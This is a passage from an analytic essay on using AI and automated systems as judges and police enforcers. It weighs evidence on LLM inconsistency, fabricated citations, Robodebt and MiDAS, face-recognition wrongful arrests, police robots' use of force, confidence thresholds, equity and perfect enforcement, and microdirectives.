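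*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they did, 90 percent made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. The other 10 percent did not, so some judges may have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

The only randomised trial in court, however, found that showing a judge a risk score did not make decisions more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen set of cases, the judge saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight facts about criminal history. Without seeing it, the judge departed from its recommendation in about 30 percent of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing it reduced that to about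 25 percent. The score on its own tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. An LLM on its own also did worse than the judge.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The New York program was a more flexible model than Wisconsin's nine-factor score, and many of the judges it was compared with were inconsistent. A government can't infer from the New York simulation that a product it buys will outperform its own judges, so it would have to run a trial of that product.

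### Are LLMs consistent?

Like Judge Newsom, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) got different answers from LLMs to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, they put 500 hard questions from real disputes to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. They repeated each question word for word and turned the models' built-in randomness down as far as it would go, but the models still sometimes changed their answer about which party should win.

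A court could hide this problem by running the model only once per case, and the losing party would never learn that a second run might have gone the other way. It could reduce the problem by running the model many times and taking the majority answer, but that wouldn't help if the answer depends on how a lawyer phrases the question.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, asking in nine different wordings whether a legal term covered each one. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model answered yes to some wordings and no to others. The test is strict, because one odd wording is enough to prevent a unanimous result.

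An LLM's consistency depends heavily on the difficulty of the case. Jonathan Choi asked GPT-4.1 five disputed legal questions, each in 2,000 wordings, and concluded that LLMs are unreliable judges. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, calculated from his published figures how often the verdict changed. It changed in at most 3 percent of the wordings for two of the questions, 2 to 9 percent for a third, and 28 to 52 percent for the other two. They add that people who answered one set of Choi's questions disagreed about as much as the models did. Arbel and Hoffman favour using LLMs in contract cases, but they have a fair point that human judges would probably also be least consistent on the hardest questions.

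Their own experiments used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They removed a clause from real contracts and asked models what the clause had said or who should win a dispute about it. In one test they asked separately whether party A should win and whether party B should. The answers were compatible about 85 percent of the time. In the other cases, the result depended on which party the question named.

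The newer results are much better than the older ones, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. They still fall far short of the identical treatment that supporters promise. A claimant who loses because the clerk typed the other side's name into the question has good reason to complain.

Smaller models show a similar weakness outside court. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had LLMs rewrite American consumers' complaints about banks in 36 styles, as if people of different ages, education and income had written them. Three systems, including GPT-5-mini, then decided what the consumer should get. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. That rate is higher than it seems, because the systems seldom awarded money. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but the problem persisted among those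 that had passed a check.

The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style, so they weren't guessing. But the obvious fixes helped little. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision didn't make individual decisions more stable, and averaging over three styles reduced disagreements about money by less than one percentage point.

#### The same wrong answer every time

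An LLM can also be consistent and wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which models answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of the questions, but four of those answers were wrong. A court that measured only repeatability would have missed those four errors.

Arbel and Hoffman found a more striking example in a contract about plastic bottles. In 84 runs, a model correctly identified what the missing clause dealt with, but when asked what price the buyer had to pay under it, the model gave 84 wrong answers, 81 of them identical. On a separate set of 119 recent contracts, the six models averaged 87 percent, compared with the 59 percent that lawyers had scored on the original three contracts. But all six failed on the same five contracts, each of which seems to have departed from normal commercial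 practice, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer.

These errors are bias with almost no noise, so running the model again won't reveal them. A second model may not reveal them either, even if another company made it. People who have made an unusual bargain would lose in every court that uses such models.

### What delay costs

A decision that comes years late can be a serious wrong even if it is correct. The backlog in the Crown Courts of England and Wales was a little over 60,000 cases when it worried Buckland, and had grown to nearly 80,000 by late 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. While cases wait, witnesses forget what they saw and victims give up. Some defendants sit in prison until a jury acquits them. A machine that makes slightly more mistakes than a judge might still do less harm if it decides cases in a week rather than two years.

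Consistent decisions could also shorten the queue. Arbel and Hoffman argue that parties settle when they can predict the result, so more predictable courts would have fewer disputes to decide. But a quick and cheap court may attract claims that people now don't bother to bring.

### How speed multiplies mistakes

Speed makes a mistake more dangerous because more people suffer from it before anyone notices. The number of people harmed is

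decisions per day × share of wrong decisions × days until discovery.

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, gets 1 percent wrong, and runs for 90 days before someone discovers the problem, it harms 9,000 people. With the same error rate and delay, an office that makes 100 decisions a day harms 90.

The office is no more accurate than the system, and thousands of people may still be waiting for it to reach their cases. But the office would need almost 25 years to make as many decisions as the system makes in those 90 days, so there is far more time to find and correct the fault.

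A government can keep much of the benefit of speed by looking for mistakes early. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong decision. Officials who checked such a sample on the first day, before any decision took effect, could stop the system before it harmed anyone. This works only if they can recognise a wrong decision and are willing to stop the system. In the two best-known failures, the mistakes went on for years.

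#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office reported income for the whole year. From 2016, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She earned nothing while on benefits, but averaging her income over the year assigned A$1,000 to each of those fortnights, so she appeared to have cheated. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. The system instead sent her a notice, and she had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing.

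The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government acknowledged early on that about one in five people who received the first letters owed nothing. The legal error was much more widespread. The law did not authorize debts based on averaged income alone, so all such debts were invalid, including those of people who might have been overpaid.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that it was. The department didn't appeal, the decision wasn't binding in other cases, and the scheme continued. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to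 the judgment that approved a class-action settlement in 2021. A royal commission reported in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The averaging was simple arithmetic and involved no AI. The scheme was consistent, since anyone with the same annual income and the same benefits got the same result. Automation let the state apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without an official looking at their payslips.

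#### MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without any official reading the file. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages or tax refund.

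The agency later reviewed its own findings of fraud. About 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 findings that the system had made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 but did not finish its review until 2017. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the last fully automated finding.

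## Brittleness when the facts or the law are uncertain

Some systems do well in ordinary cases but are brittle, meaning that their reliability falls sharply when a case differs from those they were built or tested on. Robodebt and MiDAS had a different problem. They went wrong in ordinary cases because their rules were bad. People also do worse on unusual cases, but an officer can at least notice that she has never seen anything like this before, while a machine may handle the case exactly like the others.

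AI police and judges can fail under several kinds of uncertainty. A camera may be used to find people so rare that most of its alerts are false. The evidence may be poor, for instance when two witnesses contradict each other. A police robot may meet a situation that nobody tested. Or everyone may agree on the facts while the legal standard is vague, such as "reasonable" care. Better cameras would reduce the false alerts, but a court would still have to decide what "reasonable" means.

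### Looking for a few wanted people in a crowd

Suppose a camera system scans 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. It catches 99 percent of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99.
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Only about 9 percent of the alerts are right, so a machine enforcer that detained everyone it matched would detain about ten innocent people for every wanted person.

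The system's maker might still report excellent test results. If half the faces in the test belonged to wanted people, 99.9 percent of the alerts would be right. The software is the same in both places, and only the share of wanted people, called the base rate, has changed. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of wanted people the system catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly matches, the share of alerts that are right is

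*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the crowd of a million, nine in ten alerts would be right only if the system wrongly matched no more than about 1 innocent person in 91,000.

A 9 percent chance is far too low for an arrest but quite good for a lead, since the chance for a random passer-by is 0.01 percent. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 98 true alerts and one false one if the two checks made their mistakes independently. A fingerprint comparison would probably meet that condition, but a witness who looks at the same photograph probably wouldn't, because a resemblance that caused the software's error can mislead her too.

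### Arrests after a face match

American police mostly use face recognition to search a database for the person in a crime-scene image. One with millions of photographs is likely to contain people who look like the culprit, and the software can return its closest candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had ranked his old driving-licence photo only ninth among the possible matches. Police had then shown a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. She was repeating the software's comparison with much the same material, so her choice did not independently confirm the match.

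Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. In 2025, New York police arrested a man who was about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described. In both cases, the victim picked out the person's photo after facial recognition software suggested them.

A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. Officers could have ruled out most of these people with basic police work, such as checking an alibi, the investigation found. Instead they treated a lead as proof, and one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The error rate is unknown, because nobody has published a full count of searches and some wrongful arrests may never have come to light.

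In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. A machine enforcer might follow such a rule more reliably than a detective in a hurry. But it would still have to recognise whether other evidence was independent of the match, which the detectives failed to do.

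### Deciding whom to believe

A court spends much of its time deciding whom to believe. Suppose the speeding driver says she was taking an injured child to hospital, and a neighbour says the child was at home that evening. An LLM can check both statements against the hospital's admission records and what each witness said earlier, even across thousands of pages, and it could also question the driver. But if the hospital kept no record and the neighbour hides a grudge, the file may contain nothing that settles the matter.

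A human judge would have to work from the same file. She could also watch the witnesses, but that helps less than many people think. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of experiments on lie detection and found that people were right about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

LLMs have not clearly improved on this. When David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) had AI systems judge people under questioning, the systems recognised 86 percent of the lies but only about 20 percent of the true statements. If half the speakers were lying, the systems would be right 53 percent of the time. A court could not use a lie detector that classifies most honest witnesses as liars, though newer models may do better.

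A judge can decide a case without knowing who is lying, because the law gives one side the burden of proof and that side loses if its evidence is too weak. A machine judge would therefore need to estimate its own uncertainty well, but an LLM can write with equal confidence whether the evidence is overwhelming or almost absent.

### Authorities that don't exist

An LLM asked for a precedent where there is none may also invent a plausible case name, court and quotation. The two federal judges whose staff had used AI, as Ho and Martin reported, were Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. Neals's opinion, issued on 30 June 2025, contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Wingate's order, issued in July, named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the state law he was ruling on. Both judges later said that the drafts had gone out before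 the usual checks.

A party can also introduce an invented case. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it. In early 2026, India's Supreme Court took up a case in which a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh had relied on four non-existent rulings generated by AI.

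Ordinary software can catch the crudest of these mistakes by looking up each citation in a database and rejecting any it can't find. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for is much harder. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) describes a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges chose an outcome first and then asked an LLM to justify it. Because the text always agreed with them, they could easily overlook its errors. A machine judge that issued its own orders would not have even this human review.

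### An armed encounter

Police officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives. Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) explains that American courts ask what a reasonable officer would have done at the scene and give officers considerable leeway for split-second decisions. An officer who shoots someone after mistaking a phone for a gun may therefore have acted lawfully.

A robot has no life to protect, so if a man points a dark object at it, it can wait to find out what the object is. If it is a gun, the city loses a machine. *Policebots Revisited* (2025), a philosophy blog post, suggests that a robot could be built to withstand gunfire and seize an armed suspect who has barricaded himself in a building. The robot might break his bones, but it would be less likely to kill him than a bomb would. The post limits lethal force to cases such as a hostage-taker who is likely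 to kill his hostages while the robot tries to subdue him.

Peter Asaro of The New School in New York accepts the point about waiting and argues for a stricter rule. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), a draft related to his article *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, he argues that a robot would have no right of self-defence, because people can only damage it. It could use violent force only when someone threatened a person. He then argues that no robot should have the power to decide to use such force.

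Under the United Nations principles on police use of force, he says, force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, aimed at the right person, proportionate, and open to public account. The robot would first have to recognise a threat, and almost anything can be a weapon, though a hammer or a crutch usually isn't. Police have shot people holding toy guns, as well as a deaf man who did not follow spoken orders. Even experts read the same movement in opposite ways. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, defence experts said that a movement of his ankle, as he lay on the ground being beaten, was a sign that he meant to get up and fight.

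Whether someone is a threat also depends on what they intend. Asaro argues that statistics about similar people don't show what a particular person will do, and that a robot that acts on a prediction of violence may provoke it. The robot must also weigh the harm it would prevent against the harm it would cause, which is a value judgment. It has to stop when a suspect raises his hands, even though he may be pretending to surrender. Somebody must also decide how certain the robot has to be before it acts, and Asaro asks whether engineers should make that decision.

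Some of his technical doubts are dated. He was writing when Apple's Siri was an example of good speech recognition, and current models can describe a scene and discuss what a gesture might mean. But a city can't test a robot on thousands of real hostage-takings, and actors in a training hall know that nobody will die. The robot's makers therefore have the least realistic test data for the encounters in which it would have to decide whether to use lethal force.

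Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, objected even to remote-controlled armed drones. Police have a duty to use minimum force and to help people, and he said a drone could hardly do either, according to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*. He considered autonomous weapons still worse. His 2014 UN report also warned that police might rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to ask whether the force was excessive, as Common Dreams (2014) reported. That warning applies to the robot that grabs people. Because such a machine can't be killed, its owners may use force where an officer would have kept talking.

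#### MacIntosh's reply

MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, answers Asaro and Heyns. He says people would rather face a good robot that kills only those who deserve it than a bad human who kills people who don't, so "meaningful moral control" matters rather than human control. He also lists cases where a last-minute human decision would make things worse because the person is confused, slow or tempted to do the wrong thing.

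MacIntosh's best examples are situations that somebody can know in advance. A weapon that defends an aircraft carrier can fire at any fast, close object that doesn't identify itself as civilian, because nothing else should be there. But a city street is full of people who have a right to be there, and a robot would have to work out which of them are dangerous. MacIntosh accepts that a decision may need reconsidering when the facts differ from what was expected, and he would let a machine reconsider it if the machine could detect the change, which a brittle one fails to do.

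#### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers in Dallas. After a standoff, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and killed him with it. Officers steered the robot by remote control, and it made no decisions. Joh calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force, and it is one of two American cases that people often cite as steps towards robots that kill.

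A legal commentary published by the Future of Life Institute argued that there was no new liability problem, since the operator might as well have placed the bomb by hand. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, similarly said that the constitutional test for lethal force generally doesn't depend on the weapon.

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots with explosives as a last resort when lives were at risk, if senior officers authorised it. This policy too was about remote-controlled machines. After protests, the board reversed itself the following week. The Policing Project, at New York University's law school, would go further and prohibit police from using robots to injure or even threaten people.

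Remote control weakens the case for letting the machine decide. A comment on Dallas at Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, points out that a remote operator is under no pressure to shoot first. The officer can therefore wait, just as the robot can, and she can also talk to the suspect. Letting the machine decide helps only if the connection fails or a person would be too slow, and those are also the cases with the least time to correct a mistake.

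### What is reasonable?

Many legal standards use the word "reasonable", including the police officer's duty to use reasonable force. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested whether LLMs understand the word as people do. They asked 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of their 500 human participants gave the reasonable number and the others gave the ideal one. The researchers asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable number and repeated each question 20 times per model.

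The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers, but on 23 of the 25 questions the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. Most of the differences were moderate. Only four were large enough that a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human answer at least 80 percent of the time, or lower at least 80 percent of the time.

Patel and colleagues noticed that the models seemed to favour governments and companies. These were the median answers:

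| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

The models did not always favour the powerful side. They tended to set a lower fee for a permit to demonstrate and to tolerate fewer data breaches by technology companies. The researchers had not designed the questions to detect such a bias, and they call for more research. They also found that the models' answers were closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people, but these differences were small.

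The paper concludes that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. That is hard to accept for immigration detention, where the models allowed nine times as long as people did. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have answered 90 days because they recalled that rule instead of judging what was reasonable. Public opinion isn't necessarily the right measure here either, since a court would have to start from the statute.

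The models' lack of disagreement is more worrying for a machine judge. Almost all said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, and their answers on the fee for a demonstration clustered at $50, while people's varied widely. As Patel and colleagues say, the models treated a standard like a rule. When people disagree, a court can see that the question is open, but the question looks settled if 26 models give the same answer.

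The study used models released in 2024 and 2025 and gave them almost no facts. A judge deciding whether a traffic stop took too long knows what the officer was doing during those minutes. The results therefore show the models' starting points but not how well they would adjust to the circumstances, which is what a standard is meant to allow. The statistical tests also treated 20 answers from one model much as they treated answers from 20 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

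### Referring doubtful cases to a human

The usual remedy for brittleness is to let the machine decide easy cases and refer doubtful ones to a person. The machine gives each answer a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, say 95 percent, the machine issues the decision; otherwise, the case goes to a human judge. A higher threshold means fewer machine errors and more work for the judges.

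This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 95 percent are right 95 percent of the time. A system can be calibrated on its test cases and badly overconfident on others. Suppose a court gets 10,000 cases, 9,500 of them ordinary and 500 unusual.

| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 9,500 | 500 |
| Above the threshold | 8,550 (90 percent) | 400 (80 percent) |
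| Wrong decisions among these | 86 (1 percent) | 200 (50 percent) |

The machine decides 8,950 cases alone and gets 97 percent of them right. The threshold sends only 100 of the 500 unusual cases to a judge, and the machine gets about half of the other 400 wrong. Those 400 cases make up less than 5 percent of its decisions but account for 70 percent of its mistakes. A higher threshold wouldn't help much if the machine's confidence level is as high in unusual cases as in ordinary ones.

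Treating agreement between repeated runs as confidence has the same weakness. It would have missed the mistake about the plastic bottles, because Arbel and Hoffman's model gave the same wrong price almost every time. A face-recognition score has a further defect because it measures how similar two faces are, so a stranger who closely resembles a wanted person will get a high score.

A court can automatically refer certain kinds of case to a human judge, however confident the machine is. These could include any case in which a driver mentions an emergency or someone disputes what a witness saw. Officials could also review a random sample of the decisions the machine made with high confidence, to find confident mistakes. Both measures take time, and the list of automatic referrals will omit kinds of case that nobody foresaw. Clear rules that produce a bad result are a separate problem, because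 the machine's confidence about what the rule says may be justified.

Judges who use LLMs on their own initiative may be giving them the hard questions, which is the reverse of referral. Judge Newsom first turned to them after he had spent hours thinking about whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline, and dictionaries had not helped. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will consult LLMs mostly on such questions, where the models are also more likely to fail. A court that wanted to save time safely would use LLMs on routine cases and leave the hard ones to the judge.

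A police robot can refer a decision to officers only if there is time. If a man has barricaded himself alone in a house, the robot can hold its position for hours while officers decide what to do. If he has a hostage and raises his gun, the hostage may die while the robot waits for an answer. If the robot acts without one, it has to rely on a threshold that somebody chose long before.

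## Acting outside the rules

Sometimes the facts are certain and the rule is clear, but applying the rule would still be wrong. The ACLU's *Extreme Traffic Enforcement* describes a driver waiting at a red light who pulled forward into the intersection to let an emergency vehicle behind him pass. A camera flashed, and a week later he got a red-light ticket that the ACLU says no police officer would have written. The camera had correctly recorded him entering on red, but the rule exists to prevent crashes, and he had only moved to make way.

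Critics who say that machines can't act outside the rules have cases like this in mind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Legislators write rules in general words, with ordinary cases in mind.
2. Sooner or later, a case falls under the words of a rule although punishing it would not serve the rule's purpose.
3. A good official recognises this and declines to apply the rule.
4. A machine that only executes the rule applies it anyway.

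A machine enforcer will therefore sometimes commit an injustice that a good official would have avoided.

### Words and purposes

The idea behind the first three steps is ancient. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that law has to speak in general terms, although no general statement is right for every case. He called correcting the law where it fails for this reason "equity", and said that the person correcting it should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. Plato had made a similar point about general laws in the *Statesman*, in a passage that Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) quote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*.

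The standard modern example comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that every general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, where a judge has to choose whether the rule applies. He later called this feature the "open texture" of law.

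Fuller answered with a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is undoubtedly a vehicle, so the word isn't vague here. But a discussion on Decision Science News points out that the truck poses no risk comparable to that of traffic, and on that reading the rule against vehicles doesn't apply to it. An ambulance that enters the park to collect an injured visitor raises the same problem. A more precise definition of "vehicle" would help with the bicycle, but not with the truck or the ambulance.

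A mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose is not always a reason to make an exception, though. Legislators set a fixed speed limit partly so that drivers don't decide for themselves when speeding is safe, and many who think it is safe are wrong. An official has good grounds to depart from a rule only if the benefit in that case outweighs what the public loses when the rule becomes less firm.

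A rule's wording can also permit what the rule was meant to prevent. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines rules that limit driving time and constructs a pattern of driving and resting that a driver could repeat 135 times in a row, for about nine hours. Only 270 minutes of this would legally count as driving, although the driver would be exhausted. A program that applied the rules literally to driving records would find no violation. An official might notice the trick, but in many legal systems she could not punish someone for an act that no rule forbids.

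### Interpretation, mercy and disobedience

When an official lets the driver with the injured child go, she may be interpreting the law, showing mercy or disobeying. These require different things of a machine, though critics of machine enforcers often treat them as the same.

Interpretation means finding that the law, properly read, does not condemn the driver. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which covers someone who breaks a law to prevent a more serious harm. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing to hospital. If the defence applies, every driver in the same position is entitled to it, and a machine that refuses it has misapplied the law.

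Mercy applies when no interpretation of the rules would excuse the offender. A driver may have no defence, but an official can use discretion and only warn her. The driver can ask for this but can't demand it, and the next driver can't rely on it. A machine could show mercy only if a legislature gave it the discretion and someone told it, or trained it, when to be lenient.

An official disobeys when the law requires the fine and leaves her no discretion, but she refuses to impose it because she thinks the law is wrong. MacIntosh conceded that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. But a government is unlikely to buy a machine that overrules the legislature, and citizens would have reason to fear one. The objection is therefore strongest where the law allows an exception and the machine fails to make it.

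Human leniency has its own critics. In a 1960 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the legal scholar Joseph Goldstein called police decisions not to enforce the criminal law "decisions of low visibility". Someone the police arrest can challenge the arrest in court, but someone they let go has no reason to complain, so nobody reviews the decision. His examples included officers who overlooked drug offences in return for information, and officers who dropped serious assaults because the victim didn't want to prosecute. He thought the police should enforce the law fully, and that an independent board should review their policies so that legislators could reconsider laws that worked badly.

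Goldstein's article complicates the third step of the critics' argument. The discretion that lets officers excuse the hospital driver also lets them overlook speeding by white drivers, and neither decision leaves much of a record. A machine that made exceptions could log each one and the reason for it, and a legislature could see how often it made them and for whom.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

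Even people who want a machine simply to apply the rule have to decide what applying it means. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much room this leaves. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they presented the results at Stanford that April in a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

In one experiment, 52 computer science students at the United States Military Academy at West Point had two weeks to write software that issues speeding tickets, each working alone. They all received the same data, the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded on an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route.

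Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how researchers divided participants into three groups. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement the law's intent. They gave the third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit for the same trip. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route that had at most two police cars on any day.

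Much of the spread came from questions that a speed limit leaves open. One was whether a driver who spends a minute above the limit, with a sensor taking a reading every second, has committed one offence or sixty. Another was whether the program should ignore a driver who is barely over, since on hills the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Legislators never had to settle such questions, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and ignores small excesses.

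Choosing a program means choosing a policy, as with the Texas magistrates' bail formulas. The students had no legal training, and a transport ministry would presumably do better. The researchers recommend careful specifications and rigorous testing. But the experiment shows that a claim to be "only applying the law" can hide decisions that a programmer made.

Leniency doesn't always need an officer, since a programmer can write it in. Colorado's new average-speed cameras issue tickets only to drivers who are at least 10 miles per hour over the limit, CBT News reports. *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a deliberate gap between the written definition of a strike and the version that an automated system enforces. But a tolerance is still a fixed rule that ignores why someone is speeding, so it excuses a careless driver going 9 over but not a driver going 20 over with a bleeding child in the back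 seat.

### Perfect enforcement

Sensors and software could bring a government close to perfect enforcement, in which it detects every breach of a rule and punishes it to the letter. Steven Foster, a lawyer, opposes this in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, but first sets out the best case for it. Everyone would face the same law, and no official could pick a person he disliked and then search for an offence. Perfect enforcement would also expose bad laws. If cameras fined every driver who went one mile per hour too fast, angry voters would soon make their representatives raise the limit.

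Hartzog and colleagues warn that many existing laws assume that enforcement is expensive and therefore rare, so a government that automates a law without revising its penalties makes the law much harsher. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one breach in a hundred. The average fine per breach is $2. If cameras catch every breach and nobody changes the fine, the average rises to $200, an increase that no legislature voted for. A legislature could restore the old average by cutting the fine to $2.

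Legislators may prefer not to revise anything. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes strict laws with lax enforcement as "optimal hypocrisy". His example is a Maryland highway with a limit of 55 miles per hour, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. The strict limit satisfies the people who campaigned for it, and the lax enforcement satisfies drivers. Perfect enforcement would force legislators to choose between the two groups. That would be more honest, though they might not choose well.

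#### How bad laws change

A deeper objection is that unpunished breaches help change bad laws. Hartzog and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier for the view that social change sometimes requires people to break the law, and they name Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. These are not the best examples, because all three broke laws openly and went to jail, and their punishment was part of the protest. A state that punished every breach could have made them more famous. Only a state that made the breach impossible, as a car does if it won't start for a drunk driver, would have left them helpless.

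People who break a law in private need to go unnoticed. In the decades before the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against gay sex in 2003, police seldom enforced them against couples at home. Many gay people could therefore live openly enough for neighbours and relatives to see that the laws protected nobody. Perfect enforcement would have put those couples in prison or made them separate.

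Foster's case for perfect enforcement fails when a law burdens a small, unpopular group. Speeding fines annoy most voters, who can change the limit, but a law that burdens such a group may annoy hardly anyone outside it. Lax enforcement protects the group poorly, however, because any official can still use the law against it. Employers and courts also treated gay Americans as criminals even when the police had not arrested them. Repeal would have been better, but lax enforcement gave people time to win it.

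Hartzog and colleagues propose deliberately keeping some of the old inefficiency. If a city automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, it should leave people in charge of another. They describe a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked about 40 red-light recordings each morning and rejected about 20 percent of them because a photograph was blurred or a large vehicle blocked the line. He was checking the quality of the evidence, not considering equity. A photograph doesn't show why someone was in a hurry, so a city that wants equity also has to give its reviewers the driver's explanation.

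### Microdirectives

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have suggested that technology could remove much of the mismatch between a law's words and its purpose. They expect a new form of law, the "microdirective", to be as clear in advance as a rule and as adaptable as a standard. The legislature would state a goal, and machines would turn it into an instruction for one person in one situation. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney explain and criticise the idea in *AI and Microdirectives*, published on Schneier on Security.

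If the goal is to prevent injuries without slowing traffic more than necessary, a display in the car might show a limit of 35 km/h to a driver in fog, and 65 km/h as far as the hospital to the mother with the injured child. She wouldn't have to break the law and hope for mercy, because she would have permission in advance. An essay in Law & Liberty welcomes similar "computable standards" and "dynamic rules" as a way to make law clearer while accepting that many factors may influence it.

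Schneier and Penney object that the state would have to watch people constantly to know which instruction to send. Penney's research has also found that personal orders from an authority discourage people from speaking and acting freely. The body of law would grow without limit. To show that the system had treated her worse than others, a driver would need to compare her instruction with millions of others, and perhaps nobody could explain how the system produced them.

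Another difficulty is that the goal "Prevent injuries without slowing traffic more than necessary" doesn't specify how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one broken leg. Whoever gives the machine that number makes a large part of traffic law, and if nobody does, the number comes from the machine's training. A microdirective may therefore produce an excellent result for the mother, but it does so by making the law for her case rather than applying one that somebody else wrote.

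### Better judges or worse ones?

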